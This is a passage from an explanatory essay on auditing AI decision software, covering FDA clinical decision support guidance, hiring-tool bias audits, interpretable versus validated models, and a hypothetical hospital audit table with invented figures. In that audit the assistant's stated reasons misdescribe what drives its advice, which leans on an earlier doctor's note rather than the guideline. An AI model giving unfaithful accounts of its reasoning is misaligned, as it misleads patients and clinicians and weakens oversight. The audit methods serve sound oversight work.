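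The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that developers state in plain language whom the software is for, what information it needs, how they developed it, and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. The guidance also warns against overloading clinicians with information. The FDA does not consider these steps sufficient for urgent decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review.

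In one of FDA's examples, which resembles the hospital's assistant, software recommends either conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon for patients with chronic low back pain, and a clinician reviews the recommendation. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for this software if it meets the other criteria and only one option is clinically appropriate. It would regulate similar software for acute back pain after an injury. Software that gives such recommendations directly to patients also counts as a device.

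An assistant could display a guideline passage and a list of patient facts, as FDA recommends, and still base its advice on the earlier doctor's note. FDA's recommendations include no test for this. FDA also doesn't ask every developer to measure whether clinicians reject wrong advice, although some developers may need to test usability. FDA cites only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference, for its claim that urgency makes people rely more on automated suggestions. The hospital can get better evidence by testing its own staff.

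### Audits of hiring software

US federal law does not generally require employers to tell rejected applicants why they were unsuccessful. New York City's Local Law 144 instead demands evidence about outcomes. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity:

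$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 20% of one group and 30% of another, the ratio of the selection rates is 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not cover bias by age or disability. Calculating the ratio doesn't require an explanation of the model, so it can reveal a difference that the model's stated reasons omit. The ratio can't show whether that difference comes from a biased tool or from applicants' qualifications. Counterfactual tests on matched applications can help determine which.

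Compliance is hard to assess. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) looked for published audits by 391 employers in *Null Compliance* and found 18. Some of the other employers may have broken the law, but a missing audit doesn't prove it, because employers have considerable freedom to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Employers there need evidence about outcomes, and the postcode test is as useful to them as to a hospital. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to replace human judgment in significant decisions, including hiring and lending. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply. People will then be able to ask how the technology worked in their case, so businesses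 will need to explain individual decisions.

### Interpretable models or validated models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (Rudin, 2019) argues that developers should use models people can understand directly, because an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. A simple substitute that agrees with the model for 90% of people misdescribes it for the other 10%, who can't tell that their explanations are wrong.

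Rudin also finds that interpretable and opaque models often differ little in accuracy when the data consist of meaningful factors, such as age and previous convictions. For example, a short list of rules predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary system used in American courts. She proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs equally well.

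The usual objection to points systems is that much of the important information isn't organised in a form they can use. A doctor's note contains doubts, abbreviations and references to earlier visits that a points system can't process. A hospital could use a language model to extract the facts and a readable formula to make the recommendation. But if the model extracts each of four facts correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, about 11% of files will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.97⁴). The approach still has merit because staff can check four facts against a file far more easily than they can check an opaque recommendation.

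In *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) accept opaque models but doubt that current methods can explain a decision about one patient. A heat map may show which part of an X-ray influenced a model without showing what the model found there, and clinicians tend to assume it found what they would expect. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want thorough validation, including tests at other hospitals, and see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors.

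A widely used sepsis model shows why outside validation matters. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports a test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the developer's 0.76 to 0.83, and it missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Explanations shown with each alert would not have revealed these missed patients, because the model raised no alerts for them.

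Validation has limits too. A vendor can update a model overnight, whereas a drug's composition stays the same after its trial. An assistant that is accurate on average can still treat patients from one district worse. Average accuracy also gives a rejected applicant nothing to contest, so it can't replace the reasons that credit law and the GDPR require.

Although their titles suggest less agreement, Rudin and Ghassemi and colleagues both distrust explanations added to an opaque model after the fact. The hospital's choice of model depends on the task. If a readable formula performs as well as the language model on the hospital's own patients, the hospital has little reason to let the language model make the recommendation. If the language model performs clearly better, validation is the main evidence for using it, and counterfactual tests are the best available way to find reasons to give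 a patient who objects.

### The completed audit file

Suppose auditors examine the hospital's assistant after a patient complains about the advice against referral. They have the full context and can edit files and rerun the assistant, but they can't access its weights or activations. They set the questions and margins in advance. All figures are invented, and ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals.

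| Claim | Evidence | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's documents describe the assistant in use | Comparison with the logs of 50 outputs | Versions match, but six logs lack the retrieved passages | Nobody can reconstruct those six outputs |
| The advice in this patient's case follows the guideline | 100 runs per version. The assistant recommends referral in 40 with the full file, 42 without the guideline, 71 without the earlier doctor's note and 69 with a neutral note | Fails. Removing the note adds 31 points (18 to 44) | The model may also know the guideline from training, and other patients' files may give different results |
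| Postcode changes the referral rate by no more than 3 points | 300 files with two postcodes each, ten runs per version | Not shown. The difference is 4 points (0.6 to 7.4) | The effect may be within or above the margin, and its mechanism is unknown |
| The vendor has fixed the 40 mg error | One run on each of 300 files of patients over 65, after the vendor rewrote the guideline passage | No errors, so the rate is probably below 1% | Other drugs may have the same fault |
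| Written explanations raise acceptance of wrong advice by no more than 5 points | 353 decisions on wrong advice with guideline passages alone, and 353 with a written explanation added | Not shown. Acceptance rises from 30% to 40%, or by 10 points (3 to 17) | Decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike, so the true interval is wider |
| The assistant does not use an estimate of income | None, because the vendor refused access to activations | Not tested | Postcode may act through inferred income |
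| Patients can contest the advice | Review of 20 complaints | Partly supported. A clinician reviewed all 20 and changed three decisions, but eight patients received only the assistant's own stated reasons | Patients who didn't know about the assistant had no reason to complain |

On this evidence, the hospital should stop telling patients that the assistant's advice follows the guideline. A doctor who has not seen the advice or the earlier note should reassess the patient who complained. Clinicians should make referral decisions without the assistant until the vendor can show that the postcode effect is within the margin. If the hospital brings the assistant back, it should show guideline passages without the written explanations, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model, the instructions or the search tool.
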